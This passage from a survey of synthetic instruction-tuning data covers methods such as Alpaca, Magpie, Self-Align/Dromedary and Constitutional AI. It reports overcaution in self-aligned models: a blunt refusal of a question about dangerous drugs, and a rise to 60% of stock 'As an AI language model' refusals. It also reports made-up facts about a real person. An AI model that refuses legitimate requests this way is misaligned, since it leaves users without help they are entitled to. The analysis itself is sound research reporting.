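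Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, measured how much of a model's performance on SuperNI could come from learning the answer format alone. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model. On classification tasks, one training instance per task raised the share of answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%, and the share that were exactly correct from 13% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random would have scored 42.6%, so in this setting the model had learned to answer with a permitted label but almost nothing about which label was correct. With 200 instances per task, accuracy reached 52%.

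Kung and Peng also replaced the worked examples in the training prompts with wrong ones. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training instances per task. But the wrong examples were only in the input, and the model still learned to produce correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that training on wrong outputs is harmless. Format also doesn't explain everything. Alpaca, which was trained on more varied instructions, lost about 10 ROUGE-L points on SuperNI's text-generation tasks when Kung and Peng removed the task definitions at test time, so it must have been using the content of those definitions.

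Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong outputs more directly. They kept GPT-3's instructions and inputs, had text-davinci-003 regenerate all the outputs, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result. The share of top-rated answers rose from 44.4% to 54.4%. This fits the evidence from translation, where machine errors did more harm in the outputs than in the inputs. Fewer errors probably don't explain the whole gain, because text-davinci-003 may also have written in a style that the raters preferred. It had also learned from human feedback, so training GPT-3 on its outputs counts as distillation.

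Better answers raised performance by 10 points, nearly as much as the 13 points gained by adding all the generated data to the seeds. By that stage, more data of the same quality had almost no effect, so the obvious next step was to improve the quality of the outputs.

### Adding reinforcement learning to the same seeds

Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE-AF*, tried to improve the outputs without having a stronger model write them. They started from the same 175 seeds and used three much smaller base models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote 15,000 instructions with the same mix of six human and two generated examples and the same novelty filter. Before it wrote the inputs and outputs, they trained it with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT, to produce examples that score well on an automatic measure:

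$$r = 0.0078\,\mathrm{Rew} - 0.4421\,\mathrm{Und} + 0.3212\,\mathrm{Nat} + 0.1520\,\mathrm{Coh} - 0.0274$$

$\mathrm{Rew}$ is the score from a reward model made by Open Assistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and ranked conversations. The other three terms are an automatic evaluator's scores for understandability, naturalness and coherence. The formula comes from earlier work on selecting instruction data. Oddly, it penalizes understandability. No term directly measures correctness. The reward model also brings in human preferences, so the 175 seeds are not the only human input. The PPO-trained model then wrote the final dataset, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on it.

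They compared this with ordinary Self-Instruct on the same three models. The scores are average ROUGE-L on SuperNI's 119 test tasks.

| Base model, 15,000 instructions | Self-Instruct | REFINE-AF | Tasks where REFINE-AF did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.04 | 6.16 | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.44 | 6.61 | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.00 | 6.13 | 64% |

The improvements Roy and colleagues report are tiny, at most 0.17 points on a 100-point scale, though they emphasize the share of tasks that improved. With 5,000 instructions, Llama 2 13B did slightly worse with reinforcement learning than without it. All of these scores are below the 6.8 that untrained GPT-3 got in the original experiment. The models scored 30 to 37 on grammar correction, where the answer is a whole sentence, but about 2 on textual entailment, where the answer is a short label. ROUGE-L would produce this pattern if the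 models kept writing after they answered, so the test may mostly have measured failure to stop. The researchers' own ratings of answers to the 252 user instructions are better evidence for REFINE-AF, which gave more satisfying answers and fewer irrelevant ones than Self-Instruct.

In an audit of 100 examples per model, 58% to 65% of the outputs were correct, compared with 58% for GPT-3. With samples this small, the margin of error is about 10 points, so this is no clear improvement. Between 90% and 95% of the instructions were valid. Wang and colleagues had worried that Self-Instruct might depend on very large models, but by 2023 a base model with 7 billion parameters could invent tasks about as reliably as GPT-3.

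Other successors change how the model writes and checks its examples. For programming, *SelfCodeAlign* notes that earlier attempts with Self-Instruct gave worse results than training on natural pairs of instructions and responses, and attributes this to a lack of control over variety and to unvalidated responses. Its pipeline takes coding concepts from human-written functions, has the base model turn them into new tasks, and validates the solutions, which is easier for code than for most requests because code can be run. Yang and colleagues describe CoT-Self-Instruct, a 2025 version in which the model reasons step by step before giving its final answer, with gains in mathematics and general instruction following.

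## The same recipe with a trained assistant writing the data

The answers were the weakest part of GPT-3's self-generated data. From late 2022, several projects had a trained assistant write the data instead, usually including the instructions. This gives better answers for little money, but it is distillation, even though some of these projects describe their data as made from scratch or with almost no human labor.

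### Fifteen seed examples

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) used even fewer seeds than Self-Instruct, just 15 examples from the SuperNI training tasks, divided into five sets of three. Text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, was given one set at a time and wrote a fourth example. It sampled the instruction and input at random, for variety, then wrote the output by always taking the most probable token, for accuracy. This gave 68,478 examples, and rephrasing the instructions in looser language expanded them to 240,670. In an audit of 200 examples, 56.5% were fully correct, about the same as in Self-Instruct.

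They then trained T5-LM, the 11-billion-parameter base model, on 64,000 of the examples. It scored 51.9 on SuperNI, compared with 54.0 after training on 64,000 of SuperNI's own human-curated examples. Training on the generated data gave a better score on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities, with 42.0 compared with 34.6. Each example cost about $0.02 to generate, while the researchers estimated that human annotation would cost $0.50 or more per example.

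Writing 15 seeds takes about an hour, which fits the "(Almost) No Human Labor" in the paper's subtitle, but the generator had already learned to follow instructions. Honovich and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the generator with the original GPT-3, using 2,000 training examples from each model.

| Writes the instruction and input | Writes the output | Score on SuperNI validation tasks |
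|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

Given only the task and the word "Output:", GPT-3 often began with the correct answer and then ran on into repetition or tangents. It had written usable answers in Self-Instruct, where it saw complete worked examples before each answer. The instruction-tuned model didn't need the examples because its earlier training had taught it to answer and stop.

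Inventing tasks depended much less on that training, and it may not require a very strong model either. In *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had small and large assistants rewrite existing instructions into harder ones, and the same third model answered all of them. Models trained on instructions from assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters mostly performed better than those trained on instructions from assistants with 70 billion or more. Mistral 7B fully satisfied 24.4% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, when the smaller Llama model had written its training instructions, and 19.6% when the larger one had. The researchers found that larger models chose the most probable token more often, which made their instructions less varied.

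### Alpaca and the imitation objection

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) made this approach popular. The researchers gave the 175 Self-Instruct seeds to text-davinci-003, which wrote 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers to Self-Instruct's user instructions without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They were surprised by this and warned that the test was limited. Alpaca also seemed to make up facts more often than text-davinci-003, and it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being correct in 1974.

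Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, argued that such comparisons mostly measure style. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did. In one example, the best imitation model explains a reinforcement learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. Nearly everything in the explanation is false, but a rater who doesn't know the subject could easily prefer it.

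Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers modeled on a standard test, and training on them raised LLaMA's accuracy on that test close to ChatGPT's. They also accept that imitation can replace human annotation if the base model is strong enough.

Their objection applies to the claim that copying an assistant closes a gap in ability, not to copying as a way to teach assistant behavior. Their imitation models did follow instructions far better than the base models. The objection also weakens the evidence for many of the methods below, which rests on judge models, because GPT-4's ratings of the imitation models showed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

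### Magpie: a prompt with no request in it

The gap in ability largely disappears if the assistant and the student come from the same base model. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, did this with Llama 3 8B, using Meta's finished assistant to write data for the base model underneath it. They used no seed tasks at all. Magpie relies on the markers that separate the turns of a chat, and it works in two steps:

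1. The program gives the assistant only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model predicts what comes next, which is a user's request, and then marks the end of the turn.
2. The program puts this request into the full template, and the model answers it as it would answer a real user.

Random sampling makes the requests differ from run to run. They include a puzzle about three switches and three light bulbs, a plea for birthday ideas, and "What does 'sdrawkcaB' mean?" More than half are requests for information.

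It is a little surprising that this works, since instruction tuning usually gives a model no practice in writing requests. Xu and colleagues suggest that models retain some implicit memory of the instructions they saw, but they leave the question open. Part of the ability may also come from pretraining, since base models can write a user's next message when given a chat transcript.

The 8-billion-parameter assistant wrote 3 million pairs at $0.12 per thousand, and the 70-billion-parameter one wrote 1 million at $1.10 per thousand. The researchers filtered the pairs with model ratings and a reward model, then kept the 300,000 with the longest responses. The table shows how Llama 3 8B did after different kinds of training. AlpacaEval compares its responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and Arena-Hard compares them with those of an earlier GPT-4 on 500 difficult requests.

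| Training data for Llama 3 8B | Examples | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, written by the 8B assistant | 100,000 | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| Magpie, written by the 8B assistant | 100,000 | 20.2% | 15.7% |
| Magpie, written by the 70B assistant, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% | 18.9% |
| The same, plus preference training | 400,000 | 50.1% | 35.7% |
| Meta's own training | over 10 million | 22.9% | 20.6% |

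The first two rows use the same generator, so the difference comes from the method. The researchers attribute this difference to the seeds, which kept Self-Instruct's requests close to a few patterns. For preference training, the assistant wrote five answers to each request, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The student then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

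The student trained on the filtered data solved 47.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while Meta's assistant, built on the same base model, solved 71.7%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the small share of reasoning tasks in the data. Adding 150,000 examples of mathematics, code and reasoning raised the student's score to 63.1%. This fits the finding of Gudibande and colleagues that imitation helps on tasks the data covers well.

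The choice of model to write the answers also mattered. When the researchers had Qwen2 7B Instruct answer the 8B assistant's requests, the AlpacaEval score fell from 22.7% to 15.0%, a loss of about a third. They nonetheless conclude that Magpie depends little on the response generator.

Magpie makes data "from Scratch by Prompting Aligned LLMs with Nothing", according to its subtitle. The prompt is nearly empty, but Meta's alignment training shaped both the requests and the answers that the model generates. Meta has not published that training data, so outsiders can't count the human answers and rankings that Magpie relies on.

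### Nemotron-4 340B: a developer's version

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the recipe at the scale of a large commercial model. Models generated more than 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training. The first generator was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an openly available assistant from Mistral AI. NVIDIA trained an early checkpoint of its own base model on Mixtral's data. The resulting model was better than Mixtral, so NVIDIA used it as the generator for the next round.

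NVIDIA concludes that a teacher's ability does not limit its student's. This partly answers the imitation objection but doesn't contradict it. The early checkpoint was already stronger than Mixtral's base model, so the additional ability could have come from pretraining, and Mixtral's data only had to demonstrate how an assistant behaves.

The rest of the data was about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Half were used for fine-tuning. The other half, called HelpSteer2, were used to train a reward model that filtered the synthetic conversations and, in later rounds, chose the preferred answer for most prompts that had no checkable solution. On pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart, reward models of this kind were right 87% of the time on average, while language models prompted to judge were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The 98% figure measures the volume of synthetic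 data but is a poor guide to human influence, because 10,000 human judgments helped to select several hundred thousand examples.

NVIDIA also used several existing datasets with human-written material and real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Mixtral's answers to the real requests got lower helpfulness scores than its answers to synthetic ones, which suggests that the real requests were harder. In a human evaluation on 136 prompts, the finished model won 28% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model from late 2023, tied 47% and lost 25%.

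### Harder prompts and self-made preferences

If machine-written prompts tend to be easy, one remedy is to ask for difficult ones. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PiKa*, gave GPT-4o descriptions of specialists in fields such as medicine and law and had it write one demanding instruction as each of them. They sampled several responses to each instruction and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. After training on 30,000 such examples, Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 32.8%, compared with 28.4% for Meta's assistant and 24.1% for a student trained on 300,000 Magpie examples. (Meta's assistant scored 22.9% in Magpie's own tests, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.)

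Difficulty seems to explain much of the gain. With 10,000 examples each, expert-level instructions gave 31.0% and easy ones 21.9%. But making instructions harder probably helps only up to a point. Hui and colleagues had a small assistant make instructions harder three times. After the third round, a judge model rated nearly 70% of the general instructions "very hard", and students trained on that data became worse at following instructions.

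PiKa is a clear case of distillation, although its title also includes "from Scratch". GPT-4o, a commercial assistant, wrote the instructions, and a separate reward model chose the answers. GPT-4o was also the main judge in the evaluation and may have favored data it had helped to make. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini ranked the three models in the same order, but both are also OpenAI models.

Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO) removes the outside teacher. In this method, which Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, introduced, one model does all the work:

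1. It takes on a persona from a public collection and writes a request that such a person might make.
2. It writes two answers to the request.
3. It judges which answer is better.
4. It trains on the resulting preferences.

Training on 60,000 examples raised the length-controlled win rate of Google's Gemma 2 9B assistant from 51.1% to 69.2%, and that of Meta's Llama 3 8B assistant from 22.9% to 33.3%. Gemma's raw win rate rose by 28 points, compared with 18 after controlling for length, so longer answers account for part of the raw gain. Its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, from 74.28 to 74.41. The training evidently made the answers more appealing to judges without making the model much more capable, as one would expect from the imitation experiments. In this case, though, it did no general damage.

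The personas cut the share of repeated prompts from 45.7% to 0.7%. The choice of judge made the largest difference. In tests with 10,000 examples, Yin and colleagues trained Gemma on answers from either Gemma or Llama, and used either model to judge which answer was better.

| Writes the answers | Judges them | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 56.5% |
| Gemma | Llama | 58.4% |
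| Llama | Llama | 59.3% |
| Llama | Gemma | 67.3% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 70.3% |

(These scores are higher than those above because Qwen2 72B was the evaluator.) "Fully self-synthetic" is a fair description of the new data, apart from the personas. The paper calls Gemma its "base model", but only in the sense of a starting point, since Google had already trained it as an assistant. SAO relies most on Gemma's ability to judge answers, which that training plausibly improved a lot.

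### Isolating what alignment added

If students learn little knowledge from a teacher's answers, that knowledge may be noise in the training data. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, take this idea from the imitation objection and try to remove the noise. Their method, CoDIT, runs the finished assistant alongside the base model it came from and chooses each token $v$ of a response by the score

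$$s(v) = \log p_{\text{post}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{pre}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, and $p_{\text{post}}$ and $p_{\text{pre}}$ are the probabilities from the assistant and the base model. Suppose the assistant gives one token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, while the base model gives them 0.5 and 0.1. The first scores 0 and the second scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so CoDIT picks the second, which alignment made more likely.

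On its own, this rule would also favor very unlikely tokens. A token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 scores 4.6. CoDIT therefore keeps only tokens whose probability under the assistant is at least $\alpha$ times the top token's. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff in this example is 0.05, which excludes the rare token.

If post-training changed the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the score is approximately

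$$s(v) \approx \Delta\theta^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{pre}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

which is large when moving the weights in the direction of post-training makes the token more probable. The responses thus carry that change in the form of text, and a student with a different architecture can learn from it.

Ichinose and colleagues tested three teachers from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with three base models as students. Students trained on CoDIT responses outscored those trained on the teacher's ordinary responses in all nine pairings on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, and in eight of nine on length-controlled AlpacaEval. With Gemma 3 27B teaching Llama 3.1 8B, the AlpacaEval score rose from 41.4% to 52.2%. On MT-Bench, CoDIT students scored higher in only five of the nine pairings. A judge model rated the two kinds of training responses about equally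 good, so better-written answers probably don't explain the gains.

CoDIT generates only the responses. People wrote the 250,333 instructions, which are real requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The responses necessarily depend on alignment, because if post-training had changed nothing, every token would score zero and the method would have no basis for choosing between them.

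## Dromedary: sixteen written principles and five examples

The projects in the last section got better answers than Self-Instruct by using an assistant that someone else had already trained. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, tried to get better answers from a base model alone. Their method, Self-Align, turned LLaMA 65B into an assistant called Dromedary. Its main addition to Self-Instruct is a set of written rules included in the prompt when the model answers. In four stages, LLaMA writes prompts, answers them with the rules, is trained on those answers without the rules, and is then trained to give longer answers.

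### Prompts that a model is likely to get wrong

The first stage begins with Self-Instruct, in which LLaMA wrote 267,597 prompts from the usual 175 seed tasks. Sun and colleagues also wanted questions that an assistant would be likely to answer badly, so they added a second generator called Topic-Guided Red-Teaming Self-Instruct. (Red-teaming means deliberately looking for a system's failures.) They wrote 20 types of question that a model without access to current information cannot answer or may get wrong, each with a topic and a sample question. For "questions that require knowledge of future events", the topic is an election and the question is who will win the US presidency in 2028. Other types require legal expertise, real-time information or personal context, as in "What is the best diet for me?"

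LLaMA then expands these types in two steps:

1. The prompt names one question type and asks for ten varied topics that suit it, each a noun phrase of at most three words. The program removes duplicate topics.
2. A second prompt lists 20 sampled pairs of topic and type as hints. It asks for 20 instructions that a machine learning model can't answer or will answer with wrong facts.

This produced another 99,121 prompts. Choosing topics first is a simple way to get variety, because a program can detect a repeated topic much more easily than a reworded question. SAO uses personas for a similar purpose.

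Despite the name, the 20 types mostly test whether the assistant stays within the limits of its knowledge. None of them is about dangerous requests, though moral dilemmas and legal advice come closest. A few of the sample questions are easy, such as the one about the chemical formula of water.

### The sixteen principles

In the second stage, LLaMA answers these prompts with the following principles in its context. Sun and colleagues brainstormed them, drawing on Anthropic's Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and research on prompts that improve model performance.

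| Principle | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Ethical | Steer users away from illegal, immoral or harmful topics |
| 2. Informative | Give accurate, relevant and up-to-date information |
| 3. Helpful | Be positive, interesting and engaging |
| 4. Question assessment | Check that a question is valid and ethical before answering |
| 5. Reasoning | Reason rigorously |
| 6. Multi-aspect | Add detail and cover several sides of a topic |
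| 7. Candor | Admit when it doesn't know |
| 8. Knowledge recitation | Recite relevant passages, for example from Wikipedia, about things it knows |
| 9. Static | Recognize that it has no real-time information |
| 10. Clarification | Ask for details if a question is ambiguous |
| 11. Numerical sensitivity | Use the user's numbers correctly |
| 12. Dated knowledge | Treat its knowledge as ending in 2021 and possibly wrong |
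| 13. Step-by-step | Give the reasoning before the answer |
| 14. Balanced perspectives | Present both sides of a controversy |
| 15. Creative | Write poems, stories, code and similar work |
| 16. Operational | Attempt tasks that a computer could do |

Most of these rules describe good answers or the model itself, and few are ethical. The rules have to specify what the model is because a base model has no fixed role. Some rules also conflict. Rule 2 requires up-to-date information, while rules 9 and 12 state that the model has none. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that balancing competing principles may produce unexpected behavior.

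The rules and examples take up about 1,800 tokens. This left little of LLaMA's context, so the researchers limited each answer to 256 tokens, including the notes described below. They also called the assistant "Watson" in this prompt because "Dromedary" uses more tokens.

### Choosing the rules before answering

Five in-context examples show how to apply the rules. They ask who is president of the US in 2025, who Zhiqing Sun is (the paper's first author), how to sort a list of numbers with a program, what the weather is, and what family alpacas belong to. In each one, the assistant writes a short note labeled "internal thoughts" before it answers. For the question about the president, the example goes like this:

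1. The note observes that the question is about 2025, while the assistant's knowledge ends in 2021.
2. It selects rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge).
3. The answer gives September 2021 as the limit of the assistant's knowledge and declines to predict the president, as rules 7 and 12 require.
4. To be helpful anyway, it adds that Joe Biden was president at that time and recommends checking a current source.

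The program puts each new question after the five examples, and LLaMA continues with a note and an answer. If $C$ is the prompt, $x$ the question, $z$ the note and $y$ the answer, the probability of an answer is

$$p_0(y \mid C, x) = \sum_z p_0(z \mid C, x)\; p_0(y \mid C, x, z)$$

where $p_0$ is the base model. LLaMA first selects the rules and then writes an answer that depends on its selection. Without the note, it would have to weigh sixteen rules implicitly with every word.

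The notes in the five examples cite all sixteen rules except rule 1 (ethical), rule 4 (question assessment) and rule 14 (balanced perspectives), so LLaMA saw only the wording of these three. It still cited rule 1 before refusing to name the most lethal narcotic, and rule 14 before giving one argument for and one against specialized training in universities. This suggests that the written rules contribute something the examples don't, though Sun and colleagues picked these cases by hand. The refusal is also rather blunt, since a parent or a nurse might have good reason to ask which drugs are most dangerous.

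LLaMA's responses didn't always follow the rules they cited. Its response to a request for a paragraph about its family cited the clarification rule but contained no clarifying question. Another cited question assessment and then included a claim that LLaMA had helped many people that day. Both examples are from the same hand-picked set, so such errors are probably common in the full data.

Ordinary Self-Instruct prompts often triggered the rules on reasoning, step-by-step explanation and creativity, while the topic-guided prompts more often triggered the rules on reciting knowledge and presenting both sides.

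### Principle engraving

After discarding low-quality responses, Sun and colleagues had 258,878 pairs of a prompt and an answer. In the third stage, which they call principle engraving, they removed the principles, the examples and the notes, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA on what remained. They also added 910 pairs, adapted from another project, that teach the model its name and origin. Training took a single pass through the data and changed only a small set of added weights, a common economy known as LoRA. The loss is

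$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,\,y)\,\sim\,p_0(\cdot \mid C,\,x)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The prompt $C$ and the note $z$ affect which answers enter the training data, but neither is included in the input to $p_\theta$, the model being trained. This is a form of context distillation, and it frees the 1,800 tokens for the user's conversation.

Taken literally, the formula gives the fine-tuned model no way to improve on the prompted one. The loss is lowest when $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ equals $p_0(y \mid C, x)$, so a perfectly trained model would answer exactly as LLaMA did with the principles in its prompt. Sun and colleagues nevertheless report that the fine-tuned model did better than the prompted one on alignment benchmarks, although they give no scores for the prompted one. They suggest this is because a model generalizes when it trains directly on helpful, ethical and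 reliable output.

This could well be true. LLaMA might have chosen the wrong rules for one question about the weather and the right ones for twenty others. Training on all the answers pulls the model toward the usual one, much as noisy self-training smoothed out errors in translation. One simpler explanation is that the filter removed 29% of the answers, so the student learned from better answers than the prompted model produces on average.

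The sampling settings could also have helped. The researchers drew the answers at a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If LLaMA gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the training data will contain them about 84% and 16% of the time. The student learns to reproduce these sharper probabilities, so at the same temperature it will choose unlikely tokens less often than the prompted model.

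One could separate these explanations by retraining the student on unfiltered answers drawn at a temperature of 1, then testing both models on the same new questions with the same length limit. If the student still did better, generalization would be the likely reason. A stricter test would leave one type of question, such as those about future events, out of the training data and check whether the student still answers such questions with some form of "I don't know."

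The closest published evidence is weak. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), a later study of repeated self-alignment, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,000 answers that the model had written with the five examples in its prompt. It then compared the fine-tuned model with the original, giving both the same kind of examples. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model on 55% of 101 AlpacaEval prompts, and on 80 other questions the fine-tuned model won 42 times, lost 30 and tied 8. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The study also compared two prompted models, while Sun and colleagues claim that the fine-tuned model wins without the prompt.

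### Verbose cloning

The engraved model's answers were too short, probably in large part because of the 256-token limit and the brief examples. It also sometimes recited a passage from Wikipedia without addressing the question, a behavior that rule 8 comes close to requiring.

The fourth stage, verbose cloning, is meant to correct both. Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt that introduces "Dromedary (extensive)", a model that specializes in long, detailed and well-organized answers, and includes a two-paragraph self-introduction as an example of the style. With this prompt, the engraved model answered the whole collection of prompts again, now with a limit of 512 tokens. They then trained a fresh copy of LLaMA on the new answers, again without the prompt that had produced them.

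| Step | Self-Instruct | Topic-guided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by LLaMA | 267,597 | 99,121 | 366,718 |
| Answers kept after filtering | 191,628 | 67,250 | 258,878 |
| Verbose answers for the final model | – | – | 358,777 |

The last total is larger than the one before it because the researchers went back to all the prompts, including those whose first answers they had discarded. About 100,000 of the verbose answers must be to those prompts. The final model learned from a model trained on the answers LLaMA wrote with the sixteen principles in its prompt, rather than from those answers directly, so errors in applying the principles could enter at either step.

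Self-Align trains the model to be cautious and reliable first and to give detailed, helpful answers afterwards, whereas InstructGPT learned to follow instructions first. Sun and colleagues leave open which order is better. Verbose cloning improved the written answers but lowered the model's scores on several multiple-choice tests.

The verbose cloning stage may not have been necessary. The project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Dromedary*, explains that the successor model, Dromedary-2, dropped it. The researchers instead added one example to the second-stage prompt, with an answer that opens with an overview, goes into specifics and ends with a summary, and got better results than before. They had also switched to Llama 2, a stronger base model with room for 4,000 tokens, so the improvement can't be credited to the example alone. Still, a single longer example could plausibly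 have fixed much of the original problem.

### How helpful Dromedary was

Sun and colleagues measured helpfulness using 80 questions from LMSYS's *Vicuna*, which introduced a chatbot made by training LLaMA on about 70,000 user-shared conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Dromedary did better than text-davinci-003 and Alpaca but worse than ChatGPT and Vicuna.

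Dromedary, a base model trained on its own text, beat text-davinci-003, even though the latter had been trained with RLHF. But GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, and the last stage of Self-Align trains the model to write them. The researchers also helped Dromedary in this test by adding two more worked conversations to its prompt, one about a Python program and one about renewable energy.

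Dromedary did better than Alpaca and Vicuna on mathematics, coding, counterfactual questions and rough numerical estimates. When asked for $f(2)$ given $f(x) = 5x^3 - 2x + 3$, for example, Dromedary correctly answered 39, while Vicuna squared the 2 instead of cubing it and got 19, Alpaca answered 1 and text-davinci-003 answered 43. Much of this advantage probably comes from the base model. The version of Vicuna that Sun and colleagues list elsewhere in their results has 13 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Dromedary, and step-by-step reasoning improves with size.

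A good rating for a category doesn't mean the answers were right. The coding question requires a C++ program that reads a file line by line and counts how often a specific word appears. Dromedary's program reads one word at a time and counts occurrences of the word "specific".

Dromedary was weakest against ChatGPT and Vicuna on knowledge, common sense, roleplay and writing, where a good answer needs more organization. When asked for an engaging blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, it produced an encyclopedia-style list of attractions, including a national park with two active volcanoes. Vicuna wrote in the first person about going to a luau.

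Two of the failures that Sun and colleagues report are more worrying for the method. When asked about today's weather in New York, the final model gave the city's population and land area. When asked who Zhiqing Sun is, it invented a professor in California, born in 1966. The five examples include nearly identical questions with correct responses written by people, and the prompted model would have had these in its prompt. After two rounds of training, the model had evidently become more likely to recite facts than to admit ignorance, at least on these questions. Removing the notes may have contributed, since the final model no longer writes down which rules apply before it answers.

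Vicuna answered both questions well. When asked about the weather, it replied that "as an AI language model" it had no real-time information. Three of the five Self-Align examples open with the same stock phrase, which Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT conversations. The people who wrote the examples by hand may have imitated ChatGPT's style, in which case ChatGPT's training slightly influenced Dromedary through the seed data.

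### What the principles themselves contribute

Sun and colleagues did not test the effect of adding or removing principles, nor did they have people formally evaluate Dromedary's answers. They list both as future work. Later studies don't seem to have done either, though they do show how much the five examples matter.

*Step-On-Feet Tuning* describes a rebuild of the Dromedary-2 pipeline on Llama 2 7B, with the sixteen principles and five fixed examples. The researchers ran three rounds of 2,500 questions each, using the model from one round to write the answers for the next. By their count, two of the five examples were refusals. After the third round, 60.4% of the model's answers resembled "As an AI language model, I do not have the ability to…" They then replaced the fixed examples with a pool of 48, five of which were refusals, and drew four at random for each batch. This cut the share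 of such answers to 23.4%.

The new examples also improved the model after a single round, raising its MT-Bench score from 2.89 to 3.97 out of 10. They differed from the original examples in several ways, including their variety and the share of refusals. ChatGPT had also drafted about half of the new examples, so some of the improvement may be distillation. Still, a few examples clearly have a large effect on a model that trains on its own imitations of them. The researchers did not vary the principles. GPT-4 judged the written answers.

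*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares its own method with Self-Align. Applying Self-Align to a 30-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.99 to 4.11 and its score on the Vicuna questions from 8.37 to 5.79. Ordinary context distillation lowered the scores only to 6.80 and 8.12, so the damage probably came from the kind of answers the Self-Align prompt produces, which may be better than a base model's but worse than a capable assistant's. The true loss may be smaller, because researchers have less reason to tune a rival method carefully. Pang and colleagues also collected human ratings, but the comparison they report is between their own models and GPT-4, not Self-Align.

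Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) comes closest to testing how many principles a model needs. It tests whether one broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", can replace a list of specific ones. In that work, a model uses the principles to give feedback on responses, while in Dromedary, LLaMA used them to write its answers. A broad principle may be enough to judge a finished answer, but it would not have given LLaMA the information that its knowledge ends in 2021 or that it can't check the weather.

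## Principles used to judge and reward: Constitutional AI, Dromedary-2 and later work

Self-Align uses principles only while the model is writing an answer. A model can also apply them to finished text, either to correct it or to choose between two versions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did both in *Constitutional AI* (2022), a few months before Dromedary appeared. Dromedary's successor, Dromedary-2, extends Self-Align by also using principles to choose between two versions.

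### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues wanted a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They started from a model that RLHF had already made helpful, and which therefore helped with almost anything. The first stage has this model correct itself:

1. The program gives it a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app.
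2. A written request asks what is harmful about the answer. The model wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. A second request asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advised against the hacking and mentioned legal trouble.
4. The program repeats the last two steps until it has four revisions, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. A principle here is simply a pair of requests, one for the critique and one for the revision.

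The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on all the revisions. To keep it helpful, they added the RLHF model's ordinary answers to 135,296 prompts written by people. People also wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a base model wrote the rest from examples.

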